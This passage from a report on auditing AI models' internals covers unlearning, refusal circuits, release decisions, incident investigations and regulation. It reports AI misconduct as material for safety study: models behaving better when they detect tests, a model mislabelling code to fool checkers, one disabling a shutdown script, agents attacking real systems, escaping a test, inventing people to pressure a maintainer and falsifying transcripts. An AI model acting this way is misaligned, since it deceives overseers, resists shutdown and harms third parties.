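Shone and Dunlap recovered lost answers in some models by restoring a small group of altered neurons, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect, as Infobae also reports. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the group's size as a few dozen out of about 460,000 neurons. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single direction raised the share of questions where the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

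This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still there, because one direction could hardly contain the answers to so many different questions. The study did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack, and the result doesn't show that the other nine models had lost the knowledge. Hiding knowledge may still be worthwhile in a model that people can use only through a chat window, but it is much weaker protection once anyone can download the weights and edit them.

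Developers can also decide where dangerous knowledge will go before the model learns it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two projects, from December 2025 and July 2026, that confine this knowledge to particular parameters during training, so that developers can later remove those parameters or switch them off without having to search for them. But Anthropic has not tested GRAM, one such method, on models as large as its best ones, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

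### What to test again after a repair

A developer should run the same tests on the original and the repaired model, covering at least five things:

- **The original behaviour.** The developer should judge complete replies, optimise new attacks against the repaired model, and measure the behaviour in more than one way. Unlearning looked successful when models had to choose a letter, but not when researchers compared the answers' probabilities.
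- **Related behaviours.** These include other kinds of harm and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A repair for hate speech can weaken refusals about crime, as it did in Gemma.
- **General ability.** The developer should report the largest loss as well as the average. An average loss of two points concealed Qwen2.5's loss of almost eight.
- **New inputs.** The test prompts should come from datasets that played no part in finding the components or making the repair. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that models that seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests looked different when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.
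- **Further fine-tuning.** The developer should train the repaired model a little more and then repeat the other four groups of tests.

For unlearning, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a careful version of the fine-tuning test. The researchers divide the forgotten facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, into two groups, chosen so that learning one should not help a model guess the other. They retrain the model on the first group and test it on the second. If it now answers the second group correctly, the information must have survived in the weights. None of the unlearning techniques they tested removed a significant fraction of the information. 凤凰网 reports that in a 2024 experiment of this kind by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so a model that had originally scored 80% would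 be back at about 70%.

To test whether a repair to refusal lasts, the developer could fine-tune the repaired model once on ordinary harmless data, as a customer might, and once on a few examples of compliance with harmful requests, as an attacker would. The weight-scaling repair has not yet been tested in either way, and its designers acknowledge that further training might reorganise the circuit they strengthened.

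## What an audit can support in release decisions and regulation

Developers already use evidence from inside their models when deciding whether to release them, but the best-known examples involve a single direction or a written description of activations, not a circuit.

### Evidence from internals before release

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations. The direction was easy to find. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month,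 Nanda explains that the researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt describing a test and on one describing a conversation with a real user, then subtracted the second set from the first.

After this experiment, Anthropic could no longer assume that 0% was the true rate. The 8% is not the true rate either, because the edit removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested. The researchers did not need to know which heads or neurons detect a test, and the result does not identify them.

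Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to check. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An auditor who removes a model's awareness of tests therefore can't assume that measured misbehaviour will rise.

In 2026 Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, in its pre-release audits. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that this text showed Claude Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but that in most of them the model's own output almost never showed this awareness.

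The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model had used Python although its instructions prohibited macros and Python scripts. The model also added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written reasoning did not mention anyone checking the code, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers".

Anyone who reads the code can see the false label, so the autoencoder adds only evidence about the motive, and that evidence is weaker. The Decoder reports that the descriptions are accurate about 64% of the time on general topics but only 24% of the time on quotations and numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as changing the prompt. An auditor could test the motive directly by editing the mention of checkers out of the description, feeding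 the change back into the activations, and seeing whether the model still adds the label.

OpenAI's published approach relies on three ways of examining a model's behaviour, none of which requires locating a component inside it. The company runs fixed tests for known faults, monitors models during training and internal use, and gives AI agents considerable computing power to provoke misbehaviour. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make this testing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

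Anthropic has also tested its whole audit on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and reported in January 2026 that the audit could catch them. The sabotage was overt, so the result is weaker evidence that the audit would catch a model that hides what it is doing.

### Explaining what went wrong

Investigators of an incident already have a transcript of the behaviour, which gives them an advantage over auditors searching for unknown faults. Nanda considers incident investigation a tractable use of interpretability. If a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, for example, it may be malicious or only confused, and Nanda argues that a developer won't respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

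That account does not always require access to the model's internals. Nanda's team studied a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and guessed that it had found no way to both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

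The incidents of 2026 were far more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

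One of the four cases involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model considered, in only 1% of the blocks of its written reasoning, that its target might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it described the target as something built for the exercise 79% of the time and as a real machine that was part of the exercise 21% of the time. Both measures of what the model believed depend on its own account.

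The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a separate incident while testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, which AISI had deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic then restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

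*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's own simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The model's written reasoning may therefore not explain why it attacked.

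Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These terms describe the models' behaviour but don't identify what inside the models produces it. Lindsey lists both of Anthropic's reports among the investigations in which its interpretability team has invested heavily, but the figures above all come from transcripts, questions and replays.

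A causal test on the model's internals could help show whether the model's belief that it was in a simulation contributed to the attacks. Suppose the investigators found a direction that represents "this is a simulation" and removed it during the replays. If the attack rate fell from 83% to 10%, while removing random directions had little effect, the belief was helping to cause the attacks. If the rate stayed at 83%, the belief was more likely an excuse, although the edit might have missed another way the model represents it.

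### Who audits, and with what access

Investigators need access to the model to run a test like this, and in one major case they didn't have it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

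METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries that it had missed. Henry also searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none. The limits of current techniques were an obstacle as well as the lack of access. Henry points out that, according to Google DeepMind's team, most current interpretability techniques struggle with agents that reason at length in complex environments. Still, a developer that wants outsiders to investigate an incident by examining the model's internals should at least keep a working copy of the exact model involved.

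Outside evaluators gained more access in the autumn. Anthropic first signed an eight-week agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents, and allowed Anthropic employees to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

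Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments on a large scale. Goodfire is well placed to audit circuits, but its selection alone doesn't mean that OpenAI has asked it to. An evaluator with an employee's level of access may be able to read every internal document and still be unable to trace a circuit. Tracing requires the ability to read and edit activations and enough computing power for many thousands of runs. Access to earlier versions of the model would also help.

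### What the accord and the law require

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* (Mathur, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary document that asks for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. None of these terms calls for circuit analysis, and an auditor might satisfy them by checking who can copy a model's weights and whether the board sees the results of safety tests.

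The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require circuit analysis either. Under the passages Mahale quotes, companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". They must also assess the technical measures people need to interpret the system's outputs. A person subject to certain automated decisions has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

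A company could describe a system's general logic by stating what data it uses and what its designers trained it to predict. It could explain a refused loan by naming the applicant's income and existing debts. Neither explanation needs circuit evidence, and adding it is risky at present. Mahale found that circuits failed the proposed standard both for filed statements about the model as a whole and for statements addressed to a person affected by a decision. Statements to affected people focus on which part of the input mattered. Even in the simplest version, with only two possible statements, pairs of analyses disagreed 39.5% of the time, compared with 50% if analysts had tossed a coin.

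That result comes from one small model and one task, so it doesn't show how often explanations of real decisions would conflict. It is still a good reason for a regulator not to require circuit evidence yet, because two people with identical applications could receive different explanations if different analysts had examined the system.

Amodei has called for stricter legislation. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the proposal would make independent testing mandatory, give embedded evaluators access similar to employees', and let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Its other principles concern risk assessments, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pace of development. None of the principles is specifically about interpretability, although an embedded evaluator could use interpretability methods.

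### How much assurance to expect

In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the more ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He hoped that scanning a model would reveal weaknesses that output tests find only by trial and error. 2027 is now a few weeks away, and results like those of *AuditBench*, where white-box tools rarely helped, suggest that the field is still far from that goal.

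Nanda expects less of interpretability. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that models contain "all kinds of complexities and messiness", and that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised his view by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". In the talk from December 2025, Nanda called interpretability "not a silver bullet" but said that it could help other areas of safety in many ways. On this view, interpretability is one imperfect layer of protection, and a developer should not rely on it to catch a deceptive model.

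The two positions are largely compatible. A tool could meet Amodei's goal by detecting four out of five problems and still give no guarantee about the fifth. The positions conflict mainly over deception, because deceptive models may be exactly the ones the tool misses. A high average detection rate on ordinary faults would not rule that out.

Google DeepMind's team now advises other researchers to choose a measurable task related to safety and to try the simplest methods first. This advice comes from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team had judged the autoencoders largely by how accurately they reproduced activations, and could reduce the error without knowing what that achieved. It learned more by testing them on particular tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar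 data, but it mostly did not. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

*A pragmatic vision for interpretability* concedes that full reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment, and that some researchers should continue it. It also accepts that undirected curiosity may produce the most important discoveries. One commenter argued this point by asking how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

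*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the pragmatic approach makes methods that examine internals compete with black-box methods, which take less work. Research then survives because it wins the comparison, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay also criticises text descriptions of activations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase and the tool may produce descriptions of thoughts the model never had.

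The pragmatic approach is better for a developer with a release planned next month, who can use only methods that already work. But a collection of tools that each do one job well cannot support a claim about components that nobody has examined. To make that claim, a developer needs the more ambitious research to succeed. In his essay, Cammarata is more hopeful than Nanda that it will, though his estimates are about how many neurons people can interpret, not whether anyone has caught a deceptive model.

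In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had made a similar change of direction and now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons for the change make interpretability more urgent, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's investigation of the shutdown script succeeded because Gemini had written down what confused it. If future models write down less, investigators will have to look at activations more often, even for fairly simple questions.

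### Statements a report might make

Auditors can already use circuit evidence responsibly if they claim no more than it supports. The table lists statements an audit report might make, roughly from easiest to hardest to establish.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This component affects this behaviour on these inputs | Removal or patching on the stated prompts, a comparison with similar random components, and a check of complete replies |
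| This circuit matters more for this behaviour than for others | The same removal, measured on other tasks that the model can do |
| This circuit contributed to this incident | Replays of the incident on the exact model involved, with and without the circuit |
| Another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion | Repeated searches with new prompts and other defensible methods |
| Removing this circuit stops the behaviour on more than 90% of requests like these | A random sample from a defined population, with a stated limit on the chance of error |
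| The repair withstands attack | New attacks designed for the repaired model, and further fine-tuning |
| No set of up to three components can produce the behaviour on these requests | A test of every such set, or a proof that rules out many sets at once |
| No component can produce the behaviour, alone or with others, on any input | A proof that covers every input and every combination, which no current method can provide for a large language model |

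An audit can support one of these statements without supporting all the ones that are easier to establish. For example, removing a circuit may stop a behaviour on more than 90% of requests even though a second analyst would have found a different circuit. The auditor should therefore list the statements the evidence supports rather than give the model a single grade.

The evidence a developer needs also depends on the decision. If an audit finds that certain neurons make a model insert security flaws into code, the developer has a good reason to postpone the release, even if the audit covered only a few hundred prompts and other neurons may do the same thing. Finding no such neurons is a much weaker reason to release the model, because the audit could have missed them. Showing that the model has none would require the proof in the last row of the table. Without that proof, the case for release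 has to depend mainly on behavioural tests, monitoring, and limits on who can use the model and how.

### A sample finding

The following finding is invented. It concerns a model that refuses 95% of requests in a set about chemical weapons.

> In version 2.3 of the model, 12 attention heads contribute to refusals of English requests for help with chemical weapons. When the auditors replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on harmless chemistry questions, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 20% on 400 requests that had not been used to find the heads. The model's score on a general science test fell by one point. In 100 trials, removing 12 random heads from the same layers never lowered the refusal rate below 90%. An AI grader judged the complete replies, and two people checked 200 of its judgements. A second auditor, using a different search method, found nine of the same 12 heads.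 The auditors did not test other languages, longer conversations, jailbreaks or fine-tuned versions of the model. Other components may also produce refusals.

A developer could use this finding when deciding whether to publish the model's weights. Anyone who downloaded them could switch off the 12 heads, so the developer should assume that the refusals would offer little protection. The finding matters less for a chatbot available only through the developer's website, because its users cannot edit the heads. It would still help the developer choose which weights to freeze during later training. But the most worrying result for the chatbot is that the unedited model failed to refuse 20 of the 400 requests in an ordinary output test.
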